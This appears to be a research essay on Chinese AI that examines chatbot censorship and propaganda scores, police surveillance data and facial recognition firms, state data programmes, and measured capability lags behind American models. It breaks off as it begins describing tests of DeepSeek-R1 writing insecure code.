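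Another Zhipu model, GLM-Z1, gave detailed answers to all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square. When asked in Chinese, it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Its English answers show that it had the information, so a gap in its pretraining data cannot explain those refusals.

Frank also asked three generations of Qwen models 16 pointed questions in Chinese. The refusal rate rose from 6% in Qwen2.5 to 25% in Qwen3, then fell to zero in the two Qwen3.5 models he tested, which Alibaba released in February 2026. Meanwhile, the answers became more propagandistic. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts), Qwen3 scored 4.83 and both Qwen3.5 models scored 5. The same models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the shootings at Kent State University.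 Counting only refusals would have missed the censorship in Qwen3.5.

The samples are small, and 25% here means four refusals. Google's Gemini assigned the scores, and Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters. In his first screen of 46 models, which used eight questions, Kimi K2 seemed to censor questions about China far more than matching ones about the West. With 32 questions, the difference shrank from 88 percentage points to 9. Qwen's shift from silence to propaganda is believable, but the score of exactly 5 is only a rough estimate.

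Chinese chatbots behave the same way on questions about Taiwan. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six Chinese models failed a short test on Taiwan's sovereignty, and that Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning included a reminder that it "must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle", which a filter would not have put there. One of the six services used both methods, giving the official line on some questions and returning an error for "Is Taiwan a country?"

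### The American government's scores

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, asks a model open questions about China and compares each answer with a list of Communist Party talking points. The model's score is the average share of those talking points that its answers agree with. For example, an answer that agrees with one of four talking points scores 25%.

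In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek that used 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of cases in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models.

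Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with those for V3.1. They also can't be compared with Pan and Xu's refusal rates. Kimi could have scored 26% by repeating a few talking points in nearly every answer or nearly all of them in a few answers, so the score doesn't mean that it censored a quarter of the questions.

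CAISI is part of the US government, which is openly competing with China. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also chose the questions and the talking points, and different choices could raise or lower every score. Still, it has published results that don't help a campaign against Chinese AI, including Kimi's low scores in languages other than Chinese.

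Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news and found much more state propaganda in R1's answers. An OpenAI model helped score the answers, though people checked the scoring. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap showing that R1-0528, the May 2025 update to R1, was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release so far. It repeatedly answered sensitive questions with the kind of stock responses found in state media.

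A former State Department official goes further in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) and says CAISI has found this alignment with the Party deepening in every new Chinese model. The 2025 scores don't fit that claim. In December, CAISI still described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, although by then it had also tested the newer V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi was less censored in English.

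### Models released in 2026

CAISI has since tested newer models but has not published censorship scores for the two most prominent ones. CAISI (2026) measured only the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI and CAISI's July assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), examined hacking. Anzen Research, which audited K3 independently, warns that some of its figures for refusals and knowledge reflect the provider's filters as well as the model.

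The best evidence on 2026 models comes from smaller studies with different methods, such as Frank's tests of Qwen3.5 and Liu and colleagues' tests of Kimi K2.6. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the Central European think tank CEIAS asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Some of the models often ignored the country in question and recited China's official positions instead. This looks like a side effect of training, since China's rules hardly require a chatbot to defend Beijing when asked about another country's minorities. The models seem to have learned to respond this way to a kind of topic, even when the question isn't about China.

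These findings don't establish a reliable trend. Refusals have fallen in one family of models and propaganda has risen, but nobody has published the same large test, in the same languages and without filters, for each company's models since 2023.

### Which stage does most of the work

American models show the effect of pretraining data more or less by itself, because their developers don't have to satisfy Chinese regulators. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, asked seven of these models to describe more than 1,100 subjects that are sensitive in China, first in Simplified and then in Traditional characters. The wording was the same, but more of the Simplified training text has passed through mainland censors. ChatGPT's Simplified answer about the Uyghurs mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its Traditional answer accused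 the Chinese government of genocide.

All seven models showed a significant difference on at least one of the study's measures. But most refused more often in Traditional characters, the opposite of what one would expect if they had simply absorbed mainland censorship, and some differed even on random nouns with no political meaning. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences between the regions could also play a part. Their results suggest that censored pretraining data can make a model's answers blander and more favorable to Beijing, but not that it makes a model refuse a third of all political questions. In Pan and Xu's tests, American models almost never refused. Censored data could have a larger effect on Chinese models, which probably learn from more of it, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test any.

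The evidence for post-training is more direct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the activations of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers adjusted the earlier version until its activations matched the finished chatbot's on harmless text. The match also held on other topics, except for prompts that are politically sensitive in China, where the two versions' activations still differed widely. The same procedure left no such gap in Meta's Llama 2. This suggests that post-training changed how Qwen2.5 handles those topics in particular, although the researchers do not say that this was deliberate.

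The main cause of refusals depends on how people use the model. In the official apps, external filters produce most of them. The evidence for this is strong, at least for the five services that Ablove and colleagues observed directly in early 2025. In a downloaded model, post-training is probably the main cause. The comparison of R1 with V3, the English answers of GLM-Z1 and the two versions of Qwen2.5 all support this, but each covers only one or two models, and companies differ a great deal.

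Pretraining is the hardest stage to judge because Chinese developers don't publish their pretraining data, and no public pair of Chinese models differs only in whether the developer removed political material before training. Some of the fabricated answers probably come from missing data, and persuasive prompting can't produce an accurate description of an event that was absent from a model's training data.

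If this ranking is right, it weakens the claim that political control slows AI development, because filters and most post-training come after the model has learned to program and do mathematics. The claim would be stronger if companies had to purge their pretraining data so thoroughly that the model never learned the forbidden facts. At least one Chinese company did not do this, since its model GLM-Z1 could describe the Tiananmen killings in detail.

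## Police data and Chinese facial recognition companies

Censorship takes data away from AI developers, but an authoritarian state can give them data that they couldn't get elsewhere. Chinese police film the streets on a huge scale and pay private companies to process the video. If this helps the companies build better AI, authoritarian rule speeds up Chinese AI in at least one field, which counts against the claim that authoritarian control slows AI development.

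### Kai-Fu Lee's data argument

The best-known argument that China has a data advantage is mainly about data that companies collect. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, said in September 2018 that if data were oil, China would be Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*). He said that China had dozens of times as much data as the United States on mobile payments, meal deliveries and shared bikes, and he expected it to catch up in AI within five years. In a talk at New York University, he suggested that China could overtake the United States in business AI in as little as two years (NYU Tandon School of Engineering, *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*).

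Roach (2023) summarises Lee's argument that America led in discovering algorithms but China led in applying them, which was about to matter more. Lee's book *AI Superpowers* describes apps that record where people are every second of the day, how they commute and when they buy groceries. *China's oceans of everyday data* (Coyne, 2020) attributes this abundance of data partly to loose privacy rules and top-down government, which connects Lee's argument to authoritarian rule.

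Some people doubted the argument early on. The Star's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage* (2019) describes a report that listed five things that make data valuable for AI and found China behind the United States on some of them.

### From street cameras to shop cameras

Police data make for a better test than app data, because a company usually needs a government contract to get them. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese facial recognition companies and proposed that police contracts help them in four steps:

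1. The police collect video of faces from street cameras, and may also have photographs labelled with names.
2. They hire a company to build a system that recognises people. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.
3. The company trains its algorithm on these images. Seeing the same face many times, from different angles, makes the algorithm more accurate.
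4. The company uses the data or the trained algorithm again in commercial products, such as software that tracks shoppers around a store.

Step 4 can work even if the company has to leave the video with the police, because the trained algorithm keeps much of what made the video useful.

A contract could also reduce a company's commercial output, since engineers who are working for the police can't work on products for shops. In the model that Beraja and colleagues use, the effect of extra government data on commercial software is a sum of four parts:

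change in commercial software = reuse of the government data + change in private data used + change in other inputs that projects can share + change in inputs that they can't share

Police and commercial projects can share tools for handling large datasets, but not an engineer's time. Reusing police data raises a company's commercial output, and better tools raise it further. But the company may also collect less data of its own and move staff to police work, which may reduce commercial output. The total effect could therefore be positive or negative.

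### How much commercial software the companies produced

Beraja and colleagues identified nearly all of China's facial recognition companies, 7,837 in total, and searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the companies' names. They found 919 companies whose first government contract came from the police or another public security agency. Chinese companies have to register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so the researchers could count each company's products. They trained a model to sort the products into commercial, government and general software.

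The researchers couldn't see how much data each company received, so their proxy was the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that local authorities had bought by the time of the contract. They called a contract data-rich if the area was above the median and data-scarce if it was below. Any police contract brings money, reputation and connections, so they compared the two groups, which should cancel out most of these other benefits.

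| Increase in products three years after the first contract | Commercial | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Data-scarce contract | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Data-rich contract | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Difference | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The difference of 1.9 commercial products is about 20% of what these companies had produced before their contracts, but only about a quarter of the total increase after a data-rich contract. The rest also followed data-scarce contracts, so it reflects other benefits of working for the police, or growth that would have happened anyway. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.9 products.

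Companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded and had already released more software, so they might have grown faster anyway. But Beraja and colleagues found no sign of this before the contracts began, and controlling for these characteristics barely changed the result. The result also held when they left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, or from a company's home province, where political connections might matter most. These companies also released more software for storing and managing data, which suggests they learned to handle large datasets, but this explained little of the commercial increase.

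The study's weakest part is its measurements. Cameras per resident are a proxy for data, and a count of products is a poor measure of their quality. The sorting model identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time. Still, the study is good evidence that surveillance data helped these companies commercially, though the effect was modest.

### Protest and police purchases

The same police contracts may help the government stay in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched purchases of facial recognition to 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of events in news reports. The episodes included protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts.

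Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A local economic shock, for example, might cause both, so the researchers also looked only at variation in unrest predicted by the weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The effect was then larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI they were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

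Showing that the technology prevented protest is harder, because the police bought it where they expected unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how weather that usually increases unrest affected different places. Where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. A larger combined stock of AI and cameras cut the effect by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks, so it is less likely that well-run local governments explain the result. But in the simplest version of the analysis, the result for AI alone is only marginally significant, so the evidence that AI suppressed unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases.

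The companies benefited too. Those whose first contract came from the police after a period of high unrest released about ten more products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and about five of the ten were commercial. These companies also released 5.5 more commercial products than companies that had won contracts from non-police agencies in places with similar unrest, but after adjusting for company size and contract value, the gap fell to 2.0 and was no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues consider this adjustment too strict because money is one of the ways a contract helps a company. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the result how much of the benefit came from data.

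The police contractors were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts didn't seem to lose out. But the study covered only facial recognition, so it couldn't show whether police demand drew talent away from other kinds of AI. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that this cycle is the main source of China's political stability or its AI industry.

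These findings support the stakes link because they suggest that AI made repression more effective. But Chinese police bought this technology years ago from Chinese companies, and an American lead in language models would not take it away from them.

### Why language models are different

Police forces and shops want nearly the same thing from facial recognition, so data from one are useful to the other. A language model, however, learns mostly from text, code and people's reactions to its answers. Street video contains almost none of this, and neither do the records in Lee's argument. A billion lunch orders can help an app predict what someone will want for lunch, but they won't help a model learn to write an essay or fix a program.

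Lee's five years ended in September 2023, when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. He had been right about facial recognition, where Chinese companies held the top four places in an American government test of accuracy that Beraja and colleagues cite. Roach argued in May 2023 that language models benefit from the free flow of ideas, which left China's leaders with a dilemma. Censorship may have mattered, but a simpler reason Lee's argument failed for language models is that much of their training text comes from public web pages, including those in Common Crawl, an archive that developers around the world use. China's huge stock of private records gave it no advantage in collecting that text.

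Most of that text is also in English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of the content on the web. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) adds that the United States has far more scientific and technical publications, again because most are in English. The shortage of Chinese text hurts Chinese developers less than the 1.3% figure might lead readers to expect, because they can also train on English text, and programming languages are the same everywhere. Lee himself founded 01.AI, which builds language models, in March 2023, according to The Wire China.

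American companies also have more users to learn from, and police camera networks do not narrow that gap. Guo and Xu put ChatGPT at more than 800 million users a week and the leading Chinese models at 10 to 150 million a month each. They point out that DeepSeek collects less data from users because it lets people download its models.

Revenue from police contracts could still help a language model company, as it probably helped the facial recognition companies. But democratic governments can buy software too, so this advantage isn't unique to authoritarian states.

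### Government data for today's models

The Chinese state has much more than video data. Li Keqiang, then premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data, according to Beraja and colleagues. Official documents and medical records could be useful for language models if agencies shared them.

China has been trying to make that happen. In October 2023 it opened a National Data Administration, which then issued a three-year plan for using data across the economy, according to *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025). By August 2026 the national data exchange system covered 15 industries and more than 50 cities, an official research academy's vice president said in ChinaTechNews' *AI Drives Systemic Expansion of China’s National Data Infrastructure, Experts Say* (2026). A government survey found that the share of leading companies using outside data to train models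 had risen from 54%. But outside data can come from other companies as well as from the state, so the survey doesn't show how much the government contributed.

Other programmes aim to increase the supply of training data directly. Stan describes a plan to build national AI datasets by 2028. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) connects a similar programme to the AI+ Initiative's plans for industry, so many of the new datasets may be more useful to factories than to chatbots. *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese-language text data have become a "more winnable" arena for China while the United States restricts China's access to technology.

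The state's help with training text comes with political control. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a curated collection of training text that Cowhig presumes includes books, magazines and government documents. He thinks the collection is meant both to improve models' Chinese and to keep their training data ideologically pure. A developer who uses it may get better-written Chinese but less material about subjects the Party wants people to forget.

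Developers can also get good Chinese text without the state. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025) reports that a shortage of high-quality datasets often limits Chinese models, and offers carefully filtered web pages and AI-written textbook material to address this. Small models trained on them did significantly better on C-Eval, a test of knowledge in Chinese. Even the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built its WuDaoCorpora dataset from 100 terabytes of raw web data, according to *GovRelBench* (2025).

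Guo and Xu doubt that state data will help much, because censorship makes the data worse and agencies don't share it well. They give no measurements of either problem, and their larger thesis is that only democratic capitalist countries lead industrial revolutions. But China has created a new national agency to promote data sharing, which suggests that its ministries weren't sharing freely.

No published study seems to measure whether any of these programmes has improved a Chinese language model. Researchers could adapt the method of the facial recognition studies. As the exchange system spreads from city to city, they could compare companies that get access early with similar companies that get it later, and see whose models improve faster on the same tests. Without such a comparison, we can use the number of datasets or cities to judge how hard the government is trying, but not whether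 its efforts are working.

State data may matter more for robots. Robot makers told Yicai Global in September 2026 that the supply of training data was growing quickly but its quality was uneven, partly because purpose-built collection sites lack the complexity of real factories (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026). Street camera footage is unlikely to fill this gap because it mostly shows people walking past, not how to pick up a part or tighten a bolt. A government might help robot companies more by getting them into working factories, but it wouldn't need to be authoritarian to do that.

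## The 2023 forecast that censorship would hold China back

In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs that Americans were overestimating Chinese AI and that censorship was one of the things that would hold it back. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. They were responding to Altman's warning to the Senate a month earlier, and they concluded that the United States could regulate its AI companies without losing its lead. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones.

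They expected China to stay behind for several reasons, and censorship was only one of them:

- Chinese labs mostly reproduced and adjusted research published abroad, so their progress depended on other countries' progress.
- They also depended on foreign chips. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese language models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese-made ones.
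- Nobody knew how to block a topic precisely. The available methods were "more like sledgehammers than scalpels", so a developer had to choose between a useful chatbot and a politically safe one, and the penalties in China pushed developers towards the safe one.
- Regulation was heavy. Rules from January 2023 made companies "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and the April draft would have added demands about training data.

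A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might recall 1989.

Toner, Xiao and Ding mentioned training data mainly because of the April draft. A year later, Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* emphasized it more. By then companies were reportedly preparing 20,000 to 70,000 test questions for the internet regulator, far more than the minimum in the official standard. Axios argued that removing sensitive material from the data slowed training, and that political guardrails took staff and computing power that could have improved the models. It suggested that these demands might affect the outcome of the race more than American chip restrictions.

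### The early reply

Marianne Lu, a Stanford undergraduate, answered this kind of argument in *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, published in the South China Morning Post. She argued that censorship restricts public chatbots, while most of the economic and military benefits of AI will come from other uses. Her main example was a Huawei model for coal mines, which monitors camera images of the ropes on mine cars and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Such a model is very unlikely to offend the Party, and the rules for generative AI don't cover it.

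Employees of Chinese technology companies told Lu that they didn't find the rules especially burdensome. Many companies were paying the same contractors who had already censored their social media platforms. Lu thought a shortage of advanced chips and the emigration of top researchers would hold China back more than the rules would.

Lu was right about the law, since the Interim Measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. But her mining example gives her reply little support, because a company usually trains one large language model and then adapts it for chat, programming and office work. If censorship damaged that shared model, industrial users would suffer too. Her reply therefore depends on whether developers can add political restrictions without damaging the model's other abilities.

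An early test suggested that they could. For *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, Yu compared four Chinese models with ChatGPT in early 2024. She used the versions on Chinese websites and the less restricted ones on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. She found a trade-off between control and quality on sensitive questions. For example, when she asked Alibaba's model on a Chinese site about the rule of law, its answer included "the rule of Frosty" and a stray Chinese phrase meaning "tomato trade". On other questions, the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT. She asked only a handful of questions, but the results already fitted poorly with a lag of two or three years.

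### Measuring the lag

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score and found when the best American model had last scored at or below that level, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. Chinese models lagged by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

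The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. If China had stayed two years behind, no Chinese model would have beaten GPT-4 until March 2025. When the data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

CAISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind when it tested the model in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each of these five fields equal weight. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from school examinations, in which a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

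P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together, converted the abilities to a points scale, and checked when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 800 points and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

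Later results in 2026 were mostly a little better for China. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Epoch AI calculated in May that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones, on average, since January. Open-weight models aren't all Chinese, but nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch AI had found that Chinese models and open-weight models lagged by similar amounts.

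Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, seemed to narrow the gap further. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* K3 compared less well with American models in the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, which covered only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never ran its own code on the target in 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser, while the best American models did so in about 20.

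In late November the news became less favorable to China. The headline figure was a projection by Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that American chip restrictions and measures against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, but nobody had measured a lag of that size.

The newest measurements don't show such a lag yet. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that K3.1 Pro, released in October, had reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days. On another index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it was still 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that K3.1 Pro did about as well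 on three new simulated networks as a model Anthropic had released in June, four months before it. AISI concluded that the gap in hacking had "broadly held" since July, when its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Why the figures disagree

| Source | Models | What was measured | Lag in months |
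|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | General ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | General ability | About 3 |
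| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Hacking | About 4 |

The choice of benchmarks probably matters most. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was as good as American models released two months earlier, not eight. V4 Pro did much worse on the CAISI tests whose questions aren't public. It solved 44% of the tasks in PortBench, a private programming test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. On three public mathematics competitions, it was never more than three points behind. A developer can tune a model to a public test, and the answers can also end up in the training data by accident. The competitions had also become too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

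*How far behind are open models?* describes the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests, but only four to six on public ones. This difference between tests could explain most of the gap between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the test. The lag drops when a Chinese company releases a model, then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so a test of a brand-new model gives a smaller figure than an average over the whole year. These comparisons also use only released models. If American companies keep stronger models to themselves, the true lag between the labs is longer than the table shows. Mythos 5, for instance, was not Anthropic's most capable model.

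China seems to have been roughly four to eight months behind in 2026, with the higher end more likely for unfamiliar tasks.

### How much of the lag censorship explains

Computing power explains much of the lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two leading Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. A lab with less computing power must train smaller models and, more importantly, run fewer experiments. The United States has 74% of the world's computing power, according to a White House report cited in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026).

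If the leading labs quadrupled their computing power every year and nothing else mattered, a lab with a tenth as much would be about 20 months behind. The growth rate is invented for illustration. The actual lag is less than half of that 20 months, so Chinese labs must be making up ground in other ways. One is distillation, which Epoch AI thinks can cut the computing power a lab needs several-fold. Another is better engineering. An analyst told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the work in the attention mechanism, a demanding step in running a model, about tenfold.

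So computing power alone could explain the whole lag, but censorship may still contribute. Without censorship, the lag might be three months instead of six. Epoch AI doesn't discuss censorship among the causes, perhaps because it considers the effect small, or perhaps only because it was writing about computing power.

Money and talent matter too. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Some of them may be leaving partly because of politics. If so, authoritarian rule would be slowing Chinese AI by driving researchers away. That would be part of the slowing link, but it is a different claim from the one about censoring chatbots.

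Epoch AI's index allows a crude comparison between Chinese models and uncensored models trained with similar amounts of compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b were released within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that each took just under 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. The Chinese model scored about 145 and the American one about 140. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August with perhaps 13 times as much training compute, scored 150. The French company Mistral also has far fewer resources than the largest American labs, and its Medium 3 scored 135 in May 2025, four points below DeepSeek-R1's score in January.

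If censorship seriously damaged general ability, Qwen3 should have scored lower than gpt-oss-120b, but it scored higher. The comparison has obvious problems, though, because Epoch AI's error ranges overlap slightly, OpenAI had little reason to give away its best work, and Alibaba may have trained on other companies' outputs. More training also doesn't guarantee a better model. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, xAI's Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much training as Qwen3, but it scored only two points higher.

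The timing of the lag is also hard to reconcile with a large effect from censorship. The lag peaked nine months after China's rules for generative AI took effect, then shrank while they remained in force. It is also fairly similar across very different skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking and about seven in a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture from photos. Censorship should hardly affect reasoning about furniture, so this similarity fits better with a shortage of computing power, which should affect every skill.

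Some recent delays, by contrast, have had other causes. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said it was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. New American restrictions on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign computing power. These sources were anonymous and might hesitate to blame Beijing even if its rules were a problem. Still, a rule that doubles the time between releases would be a far larger obstacle than censorship is known to be.

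A lab could make the cleanest comparison by training the same model twice, once with the political restrictions and once without them. Few outsiders could afford this for a large model, but a test on a small one would also be informative. Release records could show whether reviews delay the release of finished models. A sudden change in access to chips, such as the one in November 2026, lets researchers measure the effect of computing power while the political rules stay the same.

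In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer suggest dividing Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which depends on domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as distillation and smuggled chips. Censorship acts mainly on the homegrown part. Copying could therefore be hiding some of the harm censorship does, because a developer with poor data can train on the outputs of a model that had better data. If American companies stopped distillation, that harm might become visible.

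### Which parts of the forecast held

Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that China would not overtake the United States soon. American companies built every model that topped Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chips have remained a serious constraint on China, as the three expected.

The forecast was also right about dependence on foreign work, which has become more direct. In 2023 Chinese labs were copying published papers, and now they are accused of copying the models themselves. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models.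 China's foreign ministry has called such accusations groundless. The committee's chairmen want tougher policies towards China, but the delays at Z.ai suggest that there is some truth in the committee's conclusion.

The estimate of a two- or three-year lag may have been fair in June 2023, but within a year a Chinese model had passed GPT-4. The mistake was to assume that followers stay as far behind as they start. Copying gets easier once someone has shown that something is possible, and several labs matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

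Regulation turned out lighter than the article warned, partly because Beijing softened the April draft a few weeks after it was written. A reasonable defence is that the article described a rule that never took effect. Its point about sledgehammers is harder to defend. Chinese chatbots do refuse and distort answers on politics, but developers found ways to restrict those answers while the models kept improving at mathematics and programming. Axios' stronger suggestion, that political demands could matter more than chips, has the least support.

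### What tests of mathematics and code leave out

Nearly all of this evidence is about abilities such as mathematics and programming, which political control is unlikely to harm. Developers can train a model on millions of such problems, using software to check the answers. None of the five fields CAISI tested includes history, economics or politics.

Censorship should weaken models most in those subjects. Toner, Xiao and Ding noted that restricted topics in China include the health of the economy and the war in Ukraine. If an investor asks whether a Chinese province can repay its debts, a model that has learned to give the official account may be too optimistic, and that error would not lower its score on any of the tests in the table. The same applies to questions about whether a protest will spread or why a past policy failed, so a model could give poor advice on these subjects even if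 it is excellent at programming.

Ordinary knowledge tests might miss this too. A multiple-choice question about the French Revolution has a fixed answer that the Party doesn't mind, so a model could score well on hundreds of them and still be useless on the Cultural Revolution. A better test would pair questions that differ only in political sensitivity, such as forecasts about Chinese banks and Indian banks, and check the answers against what later happened. Researchers have compared refusals and propaganda in this way, but no published study seems to have measured forecast accuracy.

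How much censorship matters for the race depends on who uses the model. Chinese officials could legally use an unrestricted version for their own analysis, but they might not, because an analyst who passes on a model's gloomy answer about the economy takes the same risk as one who writes it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

Political training could also harm work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported evidence of this in November 2025. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 ordinary programming tasks and added irrelevant details, such as the customer's identity or location. They ran the open-weight model themselves, so DeepSeek's external filters couldn't affect the results.

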